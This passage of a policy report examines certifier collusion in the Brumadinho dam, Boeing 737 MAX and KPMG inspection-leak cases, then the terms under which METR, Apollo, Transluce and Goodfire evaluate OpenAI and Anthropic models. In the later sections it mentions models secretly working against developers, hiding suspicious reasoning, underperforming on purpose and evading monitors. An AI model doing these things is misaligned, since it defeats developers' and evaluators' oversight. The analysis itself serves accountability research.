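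Some accounts of the disaster also allege that Vale pressed the engineers to sign. If the engineers signed for fear of losing a client, that would be collusion only if Vale's staff also knew the declaration was misleading. According to the Centre, TÜV SÜD expressed condolences after the collapse but did not accept responsibility or offer compensation.

The courts have not yet settled what happened. Criminal hearings against employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD began in Brazil on 23 February 2026. They involve 17 defendants and will run into 2027, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). In Germany, Munich prosecutors had still not decided that month whether to bring charges, the campaign group ECCHR complained in *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026). In May the prosecutors said they expected to finish their investigation by the end of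 2026 or early 2027.

About 1,400 claimants are also seeking roughly €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a civil case in Munich, according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, the claimants' law firm. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the firm reported in *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026) that the court was examining TÜV SÜD's liability in more detail and would hear technical experts and witnesses.

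The civil claim accuses TÜV SÜD of negligence. Claimants who can win by proving negligence have little reason to try to prove collusion, which is harder, so even a judgment in their favour might not settle whether anyone colluded. In 2020 Brazil changed its dam law to ban the upstream construction method used at Brumadinho, in which each new level rests partly on the waste below. The ban removes a hazard without requiring anyone to determine whether the certifier was honest.

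### Boeing's employees as the regulator's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' own employees, whereas TÜV Rheinland and TÜV SÜD were at least separate from the companies they certified. Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 "authorized representatives" who checked designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers.

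The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down in response to a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the most detailed account. It documents four instances in which Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA did not give the agency information it should have had.

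In 2013, Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS, flight control software for the 737 MAX, to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it a new function would bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorized to act for the Federal Aviation Administration agreed with the approach. A Boeing lawyer later told the House Transportation Committee that the team had decided to keep using the name MCAS. The committee's staff replied that the 2013 record of that decision limited the name to internal use.

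Several representatives also knew about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". The representatives did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS kept activating. Boeing reviewed the question, found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments, and the FAA never heard about it. The approved design also included a warning for when two sensors disagreed. A representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which this warning did not work, but did not tell the FAA.

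At Boeing the same person could be both employee and inspector, and could withhold information without the company having to mislead an evaluator or win its cooperation, as a developer ordinarily would. Boeing surveyed these representatives in 2016, at the height of the certification work. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme later told the committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

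The pressure may have grown after the FAA reorganised its system of delegation. Individual engineers had previously reported to a contact at the FAA and could lose their livelihood if the agency stopped trusting them. Under the new system, Boeing appointed the representatives, and its managers stood between them and the FAA's experts. The change spared the agency many routine enquiries but made it harder for a worried engineer to reach someone outside the company.

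The committee's staff also accused the FAA of "regulatory capture". They cited cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request, and an internal survey in which 43% of respondents did not believe that the FAA delegated certification work appropriately. That survey reached only a quarter of the staff it was meant for, and people with grievances may have been the most likely to answer. The evidence that representatives withheld information is stronger because it comes largely from Boeing's own records.

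The committee's Republican leaders disputed its findings (Fortune, 2020). The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process and that limits in the agency's guidance had contributed to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS, according to CAPA's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021). Some of the failures do look like disorganisation. When Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016, it did not notify the FAA office that oversaw it. FAA test pilots in another office knew about the change but did not tell that office.

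The committee's staff acknowledge that not all four silences broke the rules. Overall, there is good evidence of conflicts of interest, concealment by Boeing and weak oversight. There is much less evidence that the FAA's certifiers knew the aircraft was dangerous and agreed to hide it. Boeing said it had cooperated fully with the committee and had "learned many hard lessons" (Claims Journal, *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes*, 2020).

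In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which among other things required an expert panel to review how the FAA delegates certification work to manufacturers. In February 2021, the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Senate Commerce Committee investigators, relying partly on whistleblowers' disclosures, concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was recertifying the aircraft. Those tests measured how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails, which Boeing had misjudged in the original certification.

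Boeing also faced a criminal conspiracy charge over the crashes. It reached a non-prosecution agreement with the Department of Justice in May 2025, and a judge dismissed the charge that November. Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion, and the deal lets it choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025). The judge said that the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed for public safety, but that he had no authority to reject it. An appeals court upheld his decision on 31 March 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

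### KPMG and the leaked inspection list

Back-checks are one of the best-supported defences against false reports, but they work only if the people who carry them out keep their plans secret. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, back-checks company audits. It inspects some of each large accounting firm's audits and keeps its selection confidential until it notifies the firm.

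In 2013, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspected 50 audits by the accounting firm KPMG and found deficiencies in 23 of them, or 46%, compared with 34% the year before. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, a member of the Board team that inspected it, and he brought confidential files with him. *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what followed, and KPMG admitted the facts in it. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him to remember who was paying him. He gave the firm the Board's list of KPMG audits to be inspected in 2015, but by then it had locked the files for all but two of them.

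In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, an inspector still at the Board who was angry about missing a promotion, telephoned a former colleague at KPMG and read her the next list, which named 13 clients. KPMG had already issued its reports on their accounts, but auditing standards gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. A group of its staff used that time to review and revise the papers for seven banks. To hide the purpose, they told colleagues that they were doing routine work on all 35 banks in an internal monitoring programme.

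The Board's inspectors found no fault that year with how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for loan losses, an area where it had often done badly. They cited two of the revised audits as examples of high quality. After the scheme came to light, the Board inspected the audits of ten other banks and found six deficient on loan losses. If advance notice had made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of all six deficient audits falling among those ten rather than the seven KPMG knew about in advance. The inspectors may have looked harder the second time, which would explain some of the gap.

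KPMG staff coordinated with individual inspectors and deceived the Board as an institution about how well KPMG had done its audits, which let weak auditing continue uncorrected. The scheme didn't require anyone to change the audit reports that investors relied on. It is the best documented of the four cases.

KPMG's leaders wanted to escape further criticism from regulators, and the inspectors could hope for jobs at the firm. In May 2015 Sweet told Cynthia Holder, a friend still at the Board, that he would hand-deliver her CV to his superior. The next day he asked her for a confidential document, and she sent it. KPMG hired her that summer, and she later took Wada's call. The SEC does not say in its order that KPMG hired her in exchange for the document. But Sweet's own move had shown Holder that the firm hired inspectors. De Chiara and Schwarz describe this kind of signal in their model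 of future jobs as side payments. *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes several Board employees as seeking jobs at KPMG while giving away the Board's secrets.

In February 2017 Wada passed on what appeared to be the complete list of 47 names for that year. Sweet began warning the partners in charge of those audits, and one of them suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the Board before anyone could alter the files.

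Six people were convicted of or pleaded guilty to federal charges. David Middendorf, the most senior of the KPMG partners, received a prison sentence of a year and a day, according to Treasury & Risk (2019), and Wada received nine months, according to Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al*. None of the convictions lasted. In 2023 prosecutors asked to drop the charges against Middendorf and Wada because they had concluded from recent court rulings that the Board's inspection plans did not count as property under the wire fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024) reports that the other four had their convictions vacated on similar grounds, the last of them in March 2024.

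Prosecutors had charged the leaks under a law written for theft by fraud, but a list of upcoming inspections is valuable only to a regulator and those it inspects. The courts did not find that the leaks had never happened. A government that plans secret back-checks of AI evaluators would be wise to make leaking the plans a separate offence.

KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, and most of the six lost or gave up their accounting licences. The firm now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) later shortened the deadline for all auditors to lock their files, partly to leave less time for improper changes. The PCAOB also strengthened its own data security and set up an internal ethics tip line.

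### How certification failures come to light

In none of the four cases did a routine inspection by the certifier expose the problem.

| Case | Time before exposure | First exposed by |
|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | Almost two decades of sales | Investigators who found industrial silicone |
| Brumadinho dam | Four months after the declaration of stability | The collapse |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Nearly 20 months from certification to the first crash | The crashes |
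| KPMG inspections | About 21 months after the first leak | A partner who became suspicious |

A disaster shows that a certificate was wrong but gives little evidence of who knew. After the 737 MAX crashes, the House committee needed about 600,000 pages of records, two dozen official interviews and several whistleblowers to work out what Boeing's representatives had withheld. At KPMG, the emails were explicit enough for investigators to show intent even though no bank had failed.

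Whistleblowers may not expose misconduct when no disaster reveals it. The partner who raised concerns at KPMG was outside the group that ran the scheme, and she noticed it only because Sweet had to warn people for the list to be useful. The SEC also found that auditors at all levels of the firm had shared answers to training exams. Nobody had reported this to the ethics hotline before the firm began its investigation.

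A scheme is also more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A scheme known to six people has a 26% chance of exposure each year, compared with 10% for one known to two. An understanding between one manager at an AI developer and the head of a small evaluator could therefore last a long time, especially if neither put it in writing.

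Researchers can study only the failures that surfaced, and these are unlikely to be typical. For example, suppliers might obtain 100 false certificates through collusion and 100 through inspectors' carelessness. If 5% of the collusive ones and 40% of the careless ones came to light, the public record would contain five cases of collusion and 40 of carelessness. Someone who counted those cases would conclude that collusion causes one false certificate in nine, when it causes half. The public record could also overstate collusion, because journalists and prosecutors may pursue a suspected conspiracy much harder than an inspector's mistake.

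Selection also distorts the lessons people draw from a single disaster. At Brumadinho, engineers changed the calculation method just before the dam collapsed, which looks like strong evidence of misconduct. If engineers made similar changes at many dams that are still standing, then either the change is weaker evidence than it seems or those dams are in danger too. Investigators could find out only by examining dams that have not failed.

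To learn how often AI safety certificates are false, a regulator has to re-examine a random sample of them, including those nobody has questioned. Duflo and colleagues did this with pollution audits in Gujarat.

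## The terms on which AI evaluators work

Investigators reconstructed the KPMG scheme from emails and testimony, but outsiders judging an AI evaluator usually have only company announcements, the evaluator's own policies and extracts from contracts. From these they can learn who pays the evaluator, who decides what it sees and who can stop it from publishing, but not whether a developer has ever used that power to change a finding.

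### Who pays

The evaluator METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It relies on donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because donors may spread commitments over several years.

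Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, believes that evaluators should charge for their work. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become a functioning industry like older, larger ones. It refuses fees that depend on the result, and it accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not work on that developer's evaluation.

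OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, and some decline. Anthropic directly pays Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In a company post that CNBC quotes, Anthropic says it does this because the work is urgent and there is no settled system for funding it. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money.

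Refusing fees removes one source of pressure, though perhaps not the most important one. In the laboratory experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés, payment by the supplier had no detectable effect on auditors, but letting the supplier choose the auditor made auditors more lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, including those they don't pay. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?"

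### Tokens, donors and jobs

METR accepts large numbers of free tokens from developers and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. At $10 per million tokens, the tokens for a single attempt at a task with a budget of 100 million tokens would be worth $1,000, and those for a thousand attempts would be worth $1 million, though the computing costs the developer less.

Only the developer can give an evaluator access to an unreleased model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its reports on models' abilities, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with a developer. The three without company involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose parameters anyone can download. METR's donors presumably want it to keep testing the most capable American models, so a developer that denied METR access could also make it harder for METR to raise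 money.

Donors may have interests of their own. Epoch AI is a research non-profit that also runs AI benchmarks. Its *Funders* records $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Epoch AI would find a donor of that size hard to replace. Depending on a donor is different from depending on a developer's fee, but a donor with strong views about AI, or with shares in an AI company, could also influence what an evaluator looks for.

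*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the leading evaluators belong to one network of funders and staff. A METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was once a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. The chief executive of Guidelight was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and also ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. The sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), criticises the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, for overlooking pending job offers and donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

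Many of the same connections involve effective altruism, a movement whose donors have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for being close to the movement. Critics can therefore suspect the same evaluator both of being lenient with developers, because its staff might want jobs with them, and of exaggerating dangers, because its donors fear AI.

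Bak-Coleman calls evaluations under these conditions "clearly captured", which goes further than his evidence. Shared donors and past jobs are conflicts of interest, or at least reasons to look for them. To show capture, he would need evidence that these ties changed what evaluators tested or concluded. In a field this small, almost anyone who knows how to test frontier models has probably worked with people who build them.

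Goodfire, a company that analyses the computations inside AI models, has a larger tie to OpenAI. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI then chose Goodfire as one of its assessors. If the report is right, Goodfire's owners turned down a large sum to remain independent. But OpenAI could try to buy the company again, and the price would depend partly on what OpenAI thought of its work.

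### Approval before publication

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require an assessor to get written approval before publishing its research. They define the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including results the assessor produced itself, and the terms of the contract are confidential too. One excerpt ends most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and allows non-commercial research based on the public version of a model. Under those terms, an assessor could repeat its tests after release and publish freely. But OpenAI could block the first results while it was still deciding whether to release the model, when a warning would be most useful.

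METR's 2025 review of the gpt-oss experiments shows another form of control. METR (2025) says that OpenAI's guidelines set out which recommendations were in scope, and calls that scope intentionally narrow. METR made 17 recommendations. It also needed OpenAI's approval for its public account, and said so at the top of that account.

By June 2026 METR had become more explicit about what such approval meant. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) says the two sides informally understood that this review would only look for confidential material, and that METR did not change any conclusion or soften its tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

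A reader who sees that warning isn't misled about METR's position, so the arrangement doesn't meet the definition of collusion. But it shows that a written contract may reveal little about the terms the parties actually follow. The contract gave OpenAI more power than METR says OpenAI used, and in another case an informal understanding could add a restriction that the contract doesn't mention.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already accepted looser terms in early 2026, when they took part in METR's pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside those companies might intentionally cause harm. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary.

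### The talks over editorial control

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to allow embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence" for its assessors, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access".

In negotiations, however, both companies had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the proposals under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential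 information without the developer's consent.

Anthropic replied that this description did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

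Neither answer flatly contradicts the Reuters account. Anthropic described its current position, and one of Reuters' sources agreed that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a developer that decides what counts as confidential can still remove a lot from them. Reuters' description of the talks relies on unnamed people, so readers cannot tell how firmly either company pressed its demands or whether they were initial negotiating positions. Wanting control over publication also does not prove that a company wants to hide danger.

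### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to Amodei's promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on AI risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which retells a TechCrunch report.

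A later Reuters report describes three tiers of third-party evaluators for Anthropic, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute these in public. Those in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

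Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to remove material only in narrowly defined categories. CNA lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture (the design of the network). But Reuters says METR can't see this material. Both accounts may be right, since METR's staff could come across protected details by accident or work them out from other evidence.

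If Anthropic removes a passage, METR can tell readers what kind of information is missing and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This makes redaction a poor way to hide a bad finding, because an objection from METR would draw attention to it. The protection depends on METR objecting, which a colluding evaluator would not do. It also applies only to what METR writes. When METR reviewed part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, the company's case relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

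The first tier gives Anthropic much more influence. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review. A developer has good reason to start cautiously with an evaluator it doesn't know well. But an evaluator may soften a finding without being asked if the company it is writing about will then decide whether to give it more access and freedom to publish. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has done so.

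### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the terms at length. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers:

- training did not reward such behaviour
- demanding tests do not bring it out
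- models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally
- OpenAI could detect it in the models' reasoning

Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo removes information, it may explain how the omission affects its conclusions.

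METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a second, broader study of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to learn, among other things, how the results affect release decisions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

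Goodfire's task is less like an evaluation. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should hesitate to count it as outside scrutiny.

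Critics said these terms fell far short of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to speak to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Some staff may be especially wary of such contact because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over information handling.

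OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR's study was narrower than METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI in many cases approves individual members of the research teams. thezvi writes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models most important for checking its main safety claims. A limited first attempt is defensible on those grounds, and a team with four months may learn more about four specific claims this way than by browsing the company's messages. But outsiders learn of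 problems left out of the plan through unscheduled conversations.

OpenAI and its assessors have disclosed many of these limits, so the evaluations are not staged. Evaluators with restricted access can also produce unwelcome findings. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they reported several new vulnerabilities. METR had published a similar result about Anthropic in March. These reports are evidence that developers do not suppress everything embarrassing. Still, a developer loses less by admitting a flaw it can fix than by publishing a finding that might delay a product.

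The table compares the main agreements. "Not stated" means that the accounts cited here give no such term.

| Agreement | Chosen by | Payment | Access | Right to publish | Right to contest redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, June 2026 | OpenAI | None | Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw reasoning | With OpenAI's approval | Not stated |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Anthropic | None | Close to an employee's, for six people | Without approval, after limited redactions | Yes, in public |
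| Anthropic and SecureBio, October 2026 | Anthropic | Not stated | Review of one chapter of a risk report | With Anthropic's approval | Not stated |
| Anthropic and Faculty, October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Early stage, less than METR's | More limited than METR's | Not stated |
| OpenAI and Apollo, November 2026 | OpenAI | Apollo generally charges market rates | Selected models, data and staff, for four months | Two reports, after redactions | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
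| OpenAI and METR, November 2026 | OpenAI | None | One large training run | After redactions | May disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce, November 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's policy is to offer pay | Selected models, tests and staff, for six weeks | After redactions, and nothing on internal-only models | May disclose major redactions |
| OpenAI and Goodfire, November 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI's policy is to offer pay | Model internals and training runs | General findings, after redactions | May disclose major redactions |

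The entries on disclosing major redactions come from OpenAI's description of its standard practice, and the individual contracts may include further terms. METR's two agreements of autumn 2026 give it very different terms, although it refuses payment in both. A reader who knew only that METR had evaluated a company "from the inside" would not know most of the terms that determine how much the evaluation can reveal.

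### Secrets that also bear on risk

Developers have serious reasons to control what information evaluators disclose. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. An embedded evaluator may see both kinds every day and later work for a competitor. Leaking a secret to a rival can't be undone, unlike wrongly removing a passage from a report, which the company can later restore.

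Small evaluators are also attractive targets for hackers. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and holds information from several of the world's leading AI developers. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed its public infrastructure for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could still reasonably worry about another attempt, especially once six METR employees have the developer's laptops.

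METR calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures. It also supported the GPT-5.6 Sol arrangement as a way to try out third-party evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. If every first contract had to grant full publication rights, some developers would probably refuse to sign, and the public would learn less.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method might make a model much better at programming but also teach it to hide its mistakes. An evaluator can't fully explain the danger without describing the method. The developer has a legitimate reason to remove that description, but it also benefits if readers underestimate the problem. Readers who see only the redacted report can't tell which reason mattered more to the developer. An evaluator that has seen both versions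 can at least say whether the remaining text gives a fair impression.

Some protections for secrets could weaken evaluators' independence. An evaluator can easily comply with a rule that stops one person from working at two laboratories at once if it can send different people to each. If the rule applied to whole organisations, each evaluator would have only one frontier client, rather than the many clients that DeAngelo thought help keep an auditor honest. The organisation-wide rule does not seem to have become the norm, since METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

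Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. This can be true even when a developer's concern for secrecy is sincere, because the company that limits access to protect its secrets also decides who gets access next time.

### Taking the developer's word

Evaluators also have to rely on facts that no test of the finished model can establish. Suppose an evaluator reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers, looking for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. This works only if the developer hasn't trained the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of that reasoning. The evaluator can't tell from the text whether the developer has done so, and must inspect the training records or ask the developer.

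OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that the answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements of the model were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied updated answers to a later METR questionnaire.

Apollo's agreement uses assurances differently, to control what Apollo can report from conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can't publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The agreement calls this confirmation an "attestation", a term also used for cryptographic proofs, but here it means a statement by the company.

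For example, an engineer might mention that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a week. If OpenAI confirms this, or Apollo finds the gap in the logs, Apollo can report it, subject to redactions. If OpenAI declines to confirm it and the logs are unavailable, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because the engineer may have misunderstood what happened, and a rumour shouldn't become a published finding. But it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate but awkward remark out of the report, though Apollo can still disclose the refusal.

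If a developer says nothing about a change to its training, an investigator may struggle to prove that it meant to mislead anyone. This is much easier to prove if the developer gave a false written assurance. But an evaluator that suspects the assurance is false can still quote it and claim to have relied on it in good faith, so written assurances protect better against deception by a developer than against collusion.

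The risk of error grows with each assurance an evaluator relies on. If a conclusion depends on five assurances, each 95% likely to be true, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. A developer that set out to deceive might give several false answers at once, so the evaluator can't treat their consistency as confirmation. It would learn more by picking one answer without warning and checking it against the company's records. METR acknowledged in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that a traditional pre-release test could not rule out that future models had learned to evade monitoring. Ruling this out would require deep access to internal systems, which METR's six employees at Anthropic now largely have.

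## Disputed evaluations and reports in AI

Between November 2024 and October 2026, six episodes in AI evaluation became public in enough detail to compare with the definition of collusion. No source on any of them establishes that a developer and an evaluator deliberately colluded over an AI safety certification. This is only weak evidence that such collusion has not happened, because two people can keep a secret for years.

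Two of the six episodes concern capability benchmarks, which measure what a model can do. The arrangements resemble safety certification in that a developer supplied money or models and an outside organisation published the results. But the benchmarks are not safety certifications, and nobody relied on them as proof that a model was safe.

### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed that it scored about 25% on them. According to a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, most people at the time, including most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, believed that the questions and answers were private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements and had instructions not to discuss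 the problems by email.

OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the problems and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

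Epoch AI needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. A new version of the FrontierMath paper then thanked OpenAI for its support but did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch AI disclosed those facts in January 2025, after complaints on LessWrong.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open, especially with the mathematicians. He also wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing who was funding the work. Epoch AI later added that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but that it had told only a few, not systematically,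 and had not named OpenAI.

According to Besiroglu, OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. Commenters on LessWrong replied that OpenAI could benefit more easily without training on them, by testing many development versions of a model on the problems and keeping whichever changes raised the score. Other developers could not do this because they did not have the problems.

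Epoch AI's safeguard against this was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician said that it was still in development and that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% score. He personally thought the score was genuine. Fifty problems are also too few for a precise check. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would score between about 13% and 37% on a set of that size 95% of the time. The set could therefore reveal a score that was mostly memorised, but not an advantage of a few percentage points.

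Epoch AI had an undisclosed conflict of interest because OpenAI, one of the companies it was measuring, was a paying client and later commissioned more work from it. In form, this is closer to collusion than any of the other episodes, because a written agreement kept the relationship from readers. But Epoch AI asked to disclose the relationship before the launch, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to mislead, and OpenAI may have wanted only ordinary commercial confidentiality. Still, Epoch AI went ahead with the announcement knowing that readers would not learn who had paid.

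### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena, now called Arena, turns these votes into scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines data from two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It argues that an undisclosed policy let a few favoured providers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private variants, according to an early abstract, but the abstract for the NeurIPS conference refers only to "one provider". The critics also had a stake in the matter, since Cohere, which presents the research on its website, builds models that compete on the leaderboard.

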